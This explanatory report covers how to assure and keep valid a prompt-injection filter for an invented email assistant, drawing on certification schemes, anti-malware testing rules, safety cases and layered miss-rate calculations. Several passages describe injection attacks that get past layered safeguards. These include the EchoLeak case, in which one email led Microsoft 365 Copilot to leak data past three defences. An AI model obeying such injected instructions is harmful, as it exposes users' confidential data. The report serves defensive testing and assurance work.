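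The evaluator's verdict is pass or fail. This suits a control that either works or doesn't, such as a rule that only administrators can open a certain file, but it fits poorly with a filter known to miss 5% of attacks. ISO/IEC (2022) defines evaluation assurance levels as fixed sets of checks. A higher level means that the evaluator examined more evidence but, like a safety integrity level for software, it doesn't measure how often the product fails.

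Evaluators also look for weaknesses and judge how capable an attacker would have to be to exploit them, based on the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product that the attack requires. A weakness is exploitable if someone can use it in the product's intended environment. If only an attacker more capable than the one assumed in the security target could use it, the weakness is a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. The certificate therefore means roughly that the evaluator found no weakness that an attacker of a given ability could exploit, which is closer to a red-team result than to a miss rate.

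The invented filter would struggle to pass even an evaluation that assumes a weak attacker, because anyone who sends 14 different emails has a better than even chance of getting one past it. Its supplier could still get a certificate by narrowing the claim. The supplier might claim in the security target only that the filter blocks every email with a score above the threshold and that nobody can alter the log. The filter could meet both requirements even if most injections scored below the threshold and got through.

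The criteria allow requirements that specify a failure rate. Suppliers can write extra requirements where the standard catalogue has none that fits, and requirements for fingerprint and face recognition already include maximum error rates. Something similar is possible for injection filters, but the people writing the requirement would have to agree on which attacks to count. A fixed set of attacks would have the weaknesses of any fixed benchmark. ISO/IEC warns that using the standard with unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can lead to "meaningless evaluation results".

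### Putting certified parts together

A system built from two certified products is not automatically certified. Common Criteria has one procedure for combining separately evaluated components and another for adding a layer to an evaluated base, such as an application on a smart-card chip. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), the 2022 edition added ways of combining assurance for layered products and for components that communicate over a network.

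In the layered procedure, the first evaluator writes a special report for the second, describing the attack paths and tests considered and how well the base component's protections worked. For the email assistant, such a report could list the injections that got past the filter. The second evaluator could then try them on the model, which is the same easy test for dependent failures that the 50 missed benchmark attacks made possible. But the second evaluator also gives a pass or a fail, and does not need to calculate a joint miss rate to do so.

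### What a component can do and what a plant achieves

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. It uses three kinds of security level, which Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* explains from a component maker's point of view. The plant's owner assesses the risks and chooses a target level. Each component has a capability level, the level it can support when properly configured. After installation, the owner checks whether the achieved level meets the target.

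A certificate for a component covers only its capability. The parts of the series on components (IEC, 2019) and on complete control systems (IEC, 2019) both exclude target and achieved security levels from their scope. Even a certified system still needs a check in the plant where it runs.

The maker determines a component's capability from a list of required functions, as Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2* describes. The functions at level 2 in ISA's *Building a Resilient World* include closing inactive sessions, protecting test interfaces and checking that updates come from a trusted source. These are worthwhile for a filter, since an attacker who can install a false update doesn't need to fool the classifier. But a filter could have all of these functions and still miss half of all injections. An assessor could use such a certificate as evidence that outsiders can't easily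 disable the filter, but would need other evidence for its miss rate.

The distinction between capability and achievement would be useful for filters even without the certificate. The supplier can describe what the filter does at a given threshold, but only the company can find out what its assistant achieves with the filter installed, because only the company knows which mailboxes bypass the filter and what the model is allowed to do.

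### Published detection rates for antivirus software

Test laboratories publish detection rates for antivirus products. They expose each product to malicious files or web addresses and report the share it stopped. Each rate is a past result for one version of the product, with certain settings, on the laboratory's samples.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and security companies, sets rules for how testers and vendors should behave in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). Compliance shows that a test was conducted properly, not that the product is good, since a laboratory can comply while reporting that a product performed badly.

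The rules on samples address several problems that also affect injection benchmarks. AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2012) recommends samples that are recent, varied, common in real use and independent of security companies. A five-year-old trojan may still work, but users are unlikely to encounter it, and a malicious web address can be out of date within a day.

Fresh test samples also limit contamination. PIGuard's developers trained it on complete inputs from the existing BIPIA benchmark, but they could not have trained it on attacks that a tester collected after the product's last update. AMTSO similarly tells testers not to run their samples through cloud scanners before a test, because this could reveal the samples to the vendors.

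Testers must also confirm that each sample works, ideally in the environment they will use for the test. Detection by several antivirus products isn't enough, because vendors sometimes copy one another's mistakes. Confirmation takes time, and the samples get older meanwhile. AMTSO accepts a compromise in which the laboratory tests the products on all its samples, checks the samples afterwards, and counts only the results for valid ones.

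Adding near-copies to make a test look bigger is called "padding". AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2008) gives 50 variants of the RBot malware family as an example of a set that is not diverse. With the within-template correlation of 0.5 used earlier, those variants would carry about as much information as two independent samples.

Collections of injections can be padded too. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

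A gap of that size on 40 tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these compared only wording, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters. A supplier that advertises thousands of test attacks should therefore also report how many different techniques those attacks use.

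AMTSO considers tens of samples too few for almost any test, and asks testers to state the margin of error where practical. A rate measured under these rules still predicts performance against mass attacks better than against an attacker who practises on the product, because the freshest samples in circulation were mostly written for other targets.

### Testing products that protect agents

According to AMTSO's *Documents*, AMTSO extended its guidance to AI agents on 2 September 2026, when it adopted guidelines for agent security products. The June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), covers injections in emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads, so the invented filter would fall within its scope.

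Under the draft, a tester first runs each attack without the product, and the attack normally counts only if it causes harm in that run. If the model refuses the attacker's instruction by itself, the tester reports the refusal separately and does not credit it to the product.

The baseline also changes what the miss rate means. In a set of 1,000 attacks from the earlier mixture of plain and disguised emails, the model obeys 45 of the 900 plain attacks and 55 of the 100 disguised ones. If an attack causes harm whenever the model obeys it, only these 100 attacks remain in the test. The filter misses about 23 of them, mostly disguised ones, so its reported miss rate would be 23% instead of 5%.

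That 23% is the more useful figure for this company. At that rate, the filter reduces successful attacks by a factor of 4.3, which matches the covariance calculation, and the tester never had to assume or test independence. However, the figure applies only to one combination of filter and model. According to the draft, results may not carry over to other models or even to new releases of the same one, so testers should record the model's version and settings.

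Because agents behave partly at random, AMTSO asks testers to repeat runs and report how the outcomes vary. It also distinguishes products that prevent harm from those that only raise an alert. A product can earn credit for prevention by asking the user to approve an action. If it asks every time, its score could range from 0% to 100%, depending on how the tester answers. AMTSO wants testers to report automatic blocking separately from these requests, and to state whether the user gets enough information to decide.

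False alarms and blocked work need separate figures as well. In one test that Help Net Security describes, the detector PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than a retrained model did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks. The detector discarded the whole email or document along with the injection.

The draft sets no minimum detection rate. Its test of the complete attack chain can measure the result of dependent failures, but the draft includes no test of whether two layers fail independently. Testing under AMTSO's older protocol standard has already begun. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test of AI security gateways that started in April and has a publication date of 20 July.

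### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits the last description, although the article does not use the term. Article 15 sets no minimum detection rate and no test for independence between safeguards.

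The duty applies to the whole high-risk system in its intended use. A filter could help a provider meet it but would not satisfy it alone. A tool that screens job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must consider attacks like the hidden instruction in a CV. Providers of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and no outside body has to certify the result. The invented email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

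These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Several member states had also been slow to appoint supervisory authorities.

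A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the Commission had cited the first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management system under Article 17. No cited standard yet gives providers this presumption for how well their systems withstand attacks.

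CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the corresponding cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. According to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. The scope doesn't mention a detection rate or an independence test, though the detailed requirements could include either.

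To speed up the AI standards, the European standards bodies allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation has a positive outcome. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first published version could therefore still contain a flaw that a commenter had pointed out, such as a test that ignores adaptive attackers. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

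### Functional safety and official guidance

ISO and IEC also published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in functional safety, the field that produced the integrity levels. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No sufficient methods are yet known for the third. The report offers guidance but contains no requirements to certify against, so it cannot be used to assign a filter an integrity level.

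*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the underlying disagreement as being about how much credit an assessor should give a machine-learning component. At one extreme, the assessor gives it full credit because its developers trained and tested it carefully. At the other, the assessor gives it none and relies on simpler, conventionally engineered guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the second, because high confidence requires understanding how a component works inside, which they think is currently infeasible for machine learning.

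They accept that many systems need something in between. A guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to detect other vehicles, and a filter has to interpret language to recognise a disguised request. They would put further guards around such a component, ending with conventional ones. They reserve the word "assurance" for a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. By that definition, a certificate that lists a filter's functions doesn't provide assurance about how often the filter will miss such requests, however carefully the certifier checked those functions.

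Government guidance on evaluation focuses on how to gather evidence. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, published results of injection attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one developed for the agent succeeded 81%. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute advised evaluators to keep updating their attacks, allow for repeated attempts and examine each kind of harm separately.

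The UK's AI Security Institute published principles in 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must withstand, then describes the safeguards. It also collects evidence, plans how to reassess the safeguards after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. The principles concern users who try to misuse a model, but a filter supplier could follow the same steps. Each developer sets its own requirement, so the principles do not give buyers a common pass mark.

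Cyber agencies from five countries, including the US and the UK, have also issued joint guidance on AI agents. ASIS International's *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities* describes it as a discussion of risks and best practices. Following the guidance may make a system safer, but it does not certify a component.

### What a system card lets outsiders check

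Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most informative cards give attack results with and without the extra safeguards, which is close to AMTSO's baseline.

In the coding tests on the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's classifiers reduced the number of broken scenarios by a factor of about 3.3 with Opus 5 but only 1.5 with Opus 4.8. The counts are small, so some of the difference may be chance, but a supplier who reported only the first factor would overstate the protection to customers using the older model. The card's results also differ between coding, browsing and computer use, so no single percentage describes the classifiers' contribution.

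An outsider can check the arithmetic and see whether the developer reports all the scenarios or only an average over attempts. Anyone with access to the product and permission to test it can also try new attacks. Repeating the developer's experiment is harder because it requires the same scenarios, attacker and model version, and a way to turn off safeguards that may run on the developer's own servers.

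In the Common Criteria scheme, an evaluation authority supervises the evaluators. AMTSO asks testers to keep the prompts, tool records and logs long enough for vendors to dispute a result and for others to verify it. A developer that writes its own system card has no comparable supervisor. Hiring an outside firm, as Anthropic did with Trajectory Labs, adds scrutiny, but the firm still works for the company whose product it is testing.

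## How would the case for a prompt-injection filter be written and kept valid?

No certificate gives the rate at which attacks will get through the company's email assistant, so the company has to argue for a figure itself. It can do this in an assurance case, often called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a recent debate about such cases for the most capable AI models, and the company can write a smaller one for its assistant.

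The example here follows the Assurance 2.0 method. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists its parts as claims, argument and evidence, plus theories and defeaters. A theory is a general explanation that many cases can reuse, such as the covariance formula for two layers. A defeater is a specific reason a step in the case might be wrong.

### From the system claim to the filter's claim

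In the calculation borrowed from chemical plants, the company tolerated 1 successful attack in 10,000. Its stack can't meet that target, since even multiplying the three miss rates gives only 1 in 4,000. Suppose the company therefore takes payroll and customer files out of the assistant's reach, and accepts 1 success in 500 (0.002) for the less serious harms that remain. The system claim is then:

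*Of the injections that reach staff mailboxes in the next three months, no more than 1 in 500 will make the assistant carry out a harmful action.*

The claim contains a number because nobody could be very confident in a claim as strong as "the assistant is safe". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer may be able to justify a weaker claim that includes a probability much more confidently.

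The filter's claim follows from the system claim. Without the filter, the model and the gate let 1 attack in 200 (0.005) succeed. To reduce that to 0.002, the company needs to show that this version of the filter, at this threshold, misses no more than 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

That demand is harder to meet than the filter's 95% detection rate may make it seem. With the mix of plain and disguised emails used earlier, the filter misses 23% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and if every email is disguised it misses 41%.

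The supplier probably specifies only that the filter blocks any text scoring above the threshold. The National Research Council describes a 1993 accident at Warsaw airport in which software met its specification and an aircraft still crashed. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, the software disabled it until both main landing gears were compressed. The aircraft landed in heavy wind and slid on water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway, and one of the pilots died. The designers had assumed that an aircraft must be in the air unless both landing gears were compressed. A case for the filter has to state the equivalent assumptions, which connect blocking a text to preventing harm.

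The table sets out the whole case:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Test that answers the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter, no more than 1 attack in 200 succeeds | Results for the model and gate with the filter off | The gate is weak against the same attacks as the model | Give the gate the harmful actions that the filter's misses produce |
| The filter misses no more than 40% of attacks that would otherwise succeed | The filter's decisions on attacks that the model obeys | The test attacks reword a few techniques | Group the attacks by technique and recalculate the margin of error |
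| The test attacks match those that staff receive | The filter's log and a hand-checked sample of delivered mail | Somebody targets the company with disguised requests only | Report disguised attacks separately and commission an adaptive attack |
| All outside text passes the filter, and all actions pass the gate | Design and configuration records | An exempt mailbox or a second route to a tool | Send a marked, harmless text by every route and search the code for others |
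| The running versions are the tested ones | A version recorded with every decision | A supplier changes the model without notice | Repeat a short standing test every day |
| The company will notice if a claim stops being true | Incident reports and logs | Successful attacks leave no visible trace | Stage harmless "successes" and count how many anyone reports |

For the fourth claim, the company could copy Baig and colleagues, who used automated code analysis to check that every tool reached the database through the one protected path. Their system had earlier leaked through a writable file, so the company also has reason to check that the model can't alter anything the gate relies on.

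The second claim can be tested with relatively few attacks. If the filter misses 23 of 100 independent attacks that the model obeys, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for such attacks is about 31%, below the permitted 40%. This calculation counts an attack as successful once the model obeys it, so it assumes that the gate fails independently of the filter.

Some of this evidence has to be planned for before launch, because nobody can reconstruct each layer's decision and version later if the assistant doesn't record them. The National Research Council warns more generally that building a case after the software is finished is usually not feasible. It also says the case should be clear enough that reviewing it costs at most a tenth as much as writing it.

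### Recording doubts and deciding which to pursue

People who want to release a product tend to notice evidence in its favour. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, cite this confirmation bias as a reason to worry about cases that contain only positive arguments. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early paper on the method, recommends that the writers search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the developer in that search.

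*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, including the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumption behind that decision, and how much the doubt could weaken the argument. For example, a company might dismiss the objection that its filter has never been tested on German emails because its staff receive mail only in English. The card would state that assumption, so a reviewer would know to reopen the question if the company hired a salesperson in Munich.

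Attaching a single confidence figure to the finished case is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement. They would examine the positive support for the claims, the attempts to defeat them, and the doubts that remain. For a fragment of a case about cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a conclusion that depended on seven components required 99.3% confidence in each. The email case has six claims. If the assessor were 95% confident in each, adding up the six 5% doubts would leave only 70% confidence that all six are true.

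However, a false claim doesn't always lead to disaster. In the worst-case rule of Bishop and colleagues, a layer that falls short of its claim fails on every demand. A useless filter would still leave the model and the gate in place, and the success rate would be 0.005. If the assessor's doubt about the filter is x and the rate is otherwise 0.00115, as the calculation with two classes of attack gives, the expected rate is

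(1 − x) × 0.00115 + x × 0.005.

This stays below 0.002 as long as x is no more than 22%. Now suppose the assessor trusts the filter but suspects that every attack will be disguised, which would make the success rate about 0.011. The expected rate then exceeds 0.002 if the assessor puts the chance of this above about 8%. The company should therefore find out who is likely to attack it before paying for a more precise test of the filter.

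Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters in a similar way. Besides the effect on confidence, they consider whether the defeater breaks the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

If the claim for the filter fails, it may still be possible to justify the claim for the whole system. The software-based shutdown system at Sizewell B originally needed a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported the revised figure. Similarly, the email company could meet its target without relying on the filter if the gate missed 2% of harmful actions instead of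 5% (0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002).

### Comparing the credit rules

The success rate that the company calculates depends on how much credit it gives the filter. Every figure below assumes that the gate misses 5% of harmful actions, whatever kind of email produced them:

| Treatment of the filter | Success rate | Successes in 40,000 attacks | Decision the figure could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 0.00025 | 10 | Whether to pay for a test of the whole stack |
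| Credit capped at a factor of ten | 0.0005 | 20 | A rough choice between designs whose layers overlap little |
| Two classes of attack | 0.00115 | 46 | Release to staff who mainly receive mass attacks |
| No credit | 0.005 | 200 | Whether the assistant may keep running during a filter outage |
| Disguised attacks only, with the filter | 0.011 | 451 | What the assistant may do for staff whom someone might target |
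| Disguised attacks only, without the filter | 0.0275 | 1,100 | Whether the filter is worth keeping for those staff |

Multiplying all the layers' miss rates together gives a prediction that the company can test, but the company shouldn't approve a release based on that figure. If the product had exceeded 0.002, the company could have rejected the design without further testing, unless it had reason to think that the layers' strengths complemented each other.

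The cap, which comes from the process industry's rule for ordinary control systems, treats the filter as if it missed 10% of attacks instead of 5%. That would help if the supplier's benchmark had overstated the filter's performance, but here the 5% is accurate. The mistake is assuming that the model obeys 10% of the attacks that get past the filter when it actually obeys 46%, and the cap doesn't correct that. A company with a target of at most 1 successful attack in 1,000 would approve this stack under the cap, although 1 in 870 succeeds.

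A cap of 4.3 would give the right answer, because the filter actually reduces successful attacks by that factor. But the company can learn that number only by measuring how the layers' failures overlap, and it would then no longer need a cap.

Giving the filter no credit produces a cautious figure for the ordinary mix, but that figure is still too low if every email is disguised, because a rule about credit can't correct for the wrong attack profile.

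With a target of 1 in 500, the company could justify the assistant for most of its staff, but not for a finance director whom criminals are likely to single out, because about 1 disguised attack in 89 succeeds. For the director's mailbox, the company could let the assistant summarise emails but not send any.

### Removing each layer in turn

The company can check these figures by running the same attacks with one layer missing. It can switch off the filter or the gate in a test environment. It can't remove the model, but it can pass the attacker's intended action straight to the gate whenever an email clears the filter, as if the model had obeyed. With 40,000 attacks, the expected numbers of successes are:

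| Stack | Mixed attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 46 | 451 |
| Filter removed | 200 | 1,100 |
| Model assumed to obey every injection | 100 | 820 |
| Gate removed | 920 | 9,020 |

For the mixed attacks, the filter reduces successes by a factor of 4.3, the model by 2.2 and the gate by 20. These factors multiply to about 190, but the whole stack stops all but 1 attack in 870, because the filter and the model stop many of the same attacks. When the company removes one of them, the other still stops those attacks, so they count towards neither layer's factor.

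The credit for a layer therefore depends on which layers the assessor has already counted. If the assessor counts the filter first, the filter gets a factor of 20 and the model gets 2.2. If the assessor counts the model first, the model gets a factor of ten and the filter gets 4.3. In either order, the two together reduce successes by a factor of about 43. The supplier's factor of 20 is consistent with the measurements as long as the company then credits the model with only 2.2. It would be wrong to credit both layers as if each had been counted first.

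A similar experiment by Yang shows why a layer's miss rate when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Yang took each possible set of three model judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an extra layer would have stopped. Across the four sets, counting referrals to a person as misses, the rules would have stopped 86 such actions and a fourth judge 22. Even the list of 50 patterns, the weakest layer by itself, would have stopped nine. Yang calculated this from recorded decisions, which works when the layers don't influence one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed found safeguards that do, so the company should rerun the stack with a layer switched off. It should also run harmless mail through each version, because removing a layer may restore useful work as well as let attacks through.

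### Following the misses and testing the whole stack

Testing the later layers on the attacks the filter missed takes less work as a way to look for overlap, but it provides few test cases. The 50 benchmark misses would produce only about 23 harmful actions for the gate to check. Even if it stopped all of them, its miss rate on such actions could still be as high as 12%.

The system claim requires the gate to miss no more than 8.7% of these actions (0.002/0.023). If the gate let through 10 of 200, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 8.4%. Producing 200 such actions takes about 8,700 independent attacks.

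Even then, the uncertainty in the three steps compounds. If the company takes the unfavourable end of each range, which is 6.5% for the filter, 61% for the model on the filter's misses, and 8.4% for the gate, the product is 1 success in 300, which is above the target.

An end-to-end test avoids this by counting only final successes. If none of 1,500 attacks succeeded, that would support the claim at 95% confidence. But if the true rate is 0.00115, which is good enough, the stack would pass this test only about 18% of the time. With 20,000 attacks, the company could allow up to 29 successes. At the same true rate it should expect about 23, and the stack would pass about 90% of the time. The model would have to process only about 1,000 of the attacks, because the filter blocks the rest. The main expense would be collecting 20,000 attacks that aren't copies of one another.

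These attacks are fixed in advance, so the company also needs people who attack the full stack and adapt to its defences. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical AI developer might organise such a test when it wants to stop users from getting help with a large-scale attack. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the hours they spent. This case does not multiply the miss rates of separate layers, because the testers face nearly all the safeguards together.

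Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of the main test, since testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time a real attacker would lose to a ban. The email company could treat its rule of shutting out a sender after three blocked emails the same way.

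The testers should have at least the information and resources of the expected attackers, and should earn money for successful attacks. The developer doesn't train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through routine repairs that would also happen in deployment. Otherwise, the safeguards might stop only these testers.

The hypothetical attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000, but a company's attackers might be professional criminals, so its testers would need more skill. Several of the example's lowest-level claims also rest on expert assessment alone, and Clymer and colleagues expect such a case to be highly uncertain in practice. For the email assistant, the adaptive test would support a separate claim about the skill and hours needed to break the stack. The company shouldn't average the test's results into the 0.00115 figure.

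### EchoLeak

The assumption that the gate fails independently is the weakest part of the comparison above, as the EchoLeak vulnerability shows. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim demonstrated that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files, leak confidential data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past a prompt-injection classifier, a filter on the assistant's output, and a restriction on which outside addresses the user's browser could contact.

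Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused a concrete leak of data from an AI system in commercial use. Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had exploited it. The company told Fortune (2025) that customers were unaffected and that it was adding further defence-in-depth measures.

One successful attack is almost no evidence of the average miss rates of the three safeguards, which could all have been very low. The safeguards also worked in different ways, and two of them were not designed to detect injections. The researchers found a separate gap in each safeguard and exploited all three gaps in one attack. Layers that fail independently on ordinary traffic can fail together when someone searches for an attack that gets past all of them.

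In the invented stack, the gate's 5% miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in a test. An attacker who had found an action that the gate always allows would ask for that one. If the emails were also disguised, nearly 23% of them would succeed, instead of 1.1%. Reddy and Gujral recommend better filtering and stricter separation of outside text from internal data. EchoLeak is a strong reason for the company to have its adaptive testers attack the gate and the filter together.

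### A quiet year as evidence

Some months without an incident at the company would not prove that the filter works. The National Research Council thinks that field trials can rarely provide high confidence, even for software with modest requirements. Prompt injection adds another problem, because nobody may notice a successful attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported a warning that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to EchoLeak until shortly before its disclosure, and those organisations had presumably seen nothing wrong.

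Suppose staff notice 2% of successful attacks, and 10,000 attacks arrive in three months. If the filter works as expected, about 11.5 attacks succeed and there is a 79% chance that nobody reports one. If the filter has stopped working altogether, 50 succeed, and the chance of no reports is still 37%. Someone who began with even odds that the filter was working should raise that probability to only 68% after three months without a report.

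If staff noticed every successful attack, the chance of three months without a report would be about 1 in 100,000, even with a working filter. So a long period without reports should make the company doubt its monitoring or its estimate of how many attacks arrive.

A year with 40,000 attacks and no noticed successes would support the system claim at 95% confidence only if the company notices at least about 4% of successful attacks. It could estimate the share it notices by having the assistant carry out 100 harmless but obviously wrong actions and counting how many are reported. That estimate could be too high, because real attackers may make their actions harder to notice.

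The gate's log offers better evidence. Over a year, about 920 attacks should get past both the filter and the model, and the gate should block about 874 of the resulting actions. If the filter and the model failed independently, the gate would block only about 190. The log would therefore show about 73 blocked attacks a month instead of 16, which would reveal within weeks that the filter and the model tend to miss the same attacks, long before anyone had counted enough successful attacks. Someone would have to trace each blocked action back to the email that caused it and separate the attacks from the gate's false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a role for detecting near misses in systems that are too important to be allowed to fail. However, the log can't help with the actions that do the damage, because the gate allows those.

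### After a change

The National Research Council holds that "a modified system is a new system", because a local change can affect parts that nobody touched. Whoever maintains the case has to re-examine the evidence after every modification, although most of it should be reusable.

An update can improve the filter's advertised miss rate while weakening the system as a whole. Suppose a retrained version catches every plain attack but misses 46% of disguised ones instead of 41%. Its overall miss rate falls from 5% to 4.6%, but the number of successful attacks out of 40,000 rises from 46 to about 51, because the model was already stopping most of the plain attacks that the old version missed. After any change to the filter or its threshold, the company should therefore repeat the test on attacks that the model obeys. The test should include some new attacks, in case the supplier trained the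 update on the old ones.

Suppliers may also replace the model without saying so, as happened in part of Yang's test. To detect this, the company can keep the 50 attacks that the filter missed and give them to the model every day. An unchanged model would obey about 23 of them on average, and more than 30 only about once in 60 days. A count above 30 would therefore be a reason to check the version and run a longer test. The company should run the full set of attacks after any known change of version, because a new model that obeys fewer of these 50 may still obey more of the others.

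A new tool or permission gives attackers new actions to ask for, so it requires fresh tests even if all three layers stay the same. Changing the gate's rules or exempting a mailbox from scanning also requires fresh tests.

Other triggers come from outside the system. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant whose safety case assumes no more than ten calls a year on a protection system. If calls are far more frequent, the operator should take the system out of service or protect it in some other way until someone has re-examined the case. The email company's claim limits only the share of attacks that succeed. If 400,000 attacks arrived instead of 40,000, 460 could succeed instead of 46 with no change in that share. The case should therefore state the volume of attacks it assumes, as well as the mix.

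A newly discovered class of attack is another trigger for reviewing the case, and fixing the reported example is not enough. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says that Microsoft reportedly had a fix for EchoLeak ready in April 2025 but delayed it after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. An earlier attempt to block the attack's routes had reportedly failed. When the company repairs its own stack, it should give the testers time to look for variations of the attack before restoring the old claim.

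The case also needs a deadline for fixing known weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing after release and promises to bring the risk back down within one month if an evaluation predicts that it will exceed the limit. In one of their simulations, a method for defeating all the safeguards became public, and the risk took three months to reach the limit because the misuse they consider takes novices weeks or months. They leave faster harms as an open problem. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after receiving the report.

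An email assistant can leak a file in seconds. The company's claim allows 80 successful attacks in a year with 40,000 attempts, and the company expects 46, which leaves a margin of 34. About 110 attacks arrive each day. If a fifth of them copied a method that beat all three layers, 22 would succeed every day and the margin would be gone on the second day. The company therefore needs someone with the authority to disable the assistant's email sending within hours and keep it disabled until the repaired stack has passed the end-to-end and adaptive tests again.
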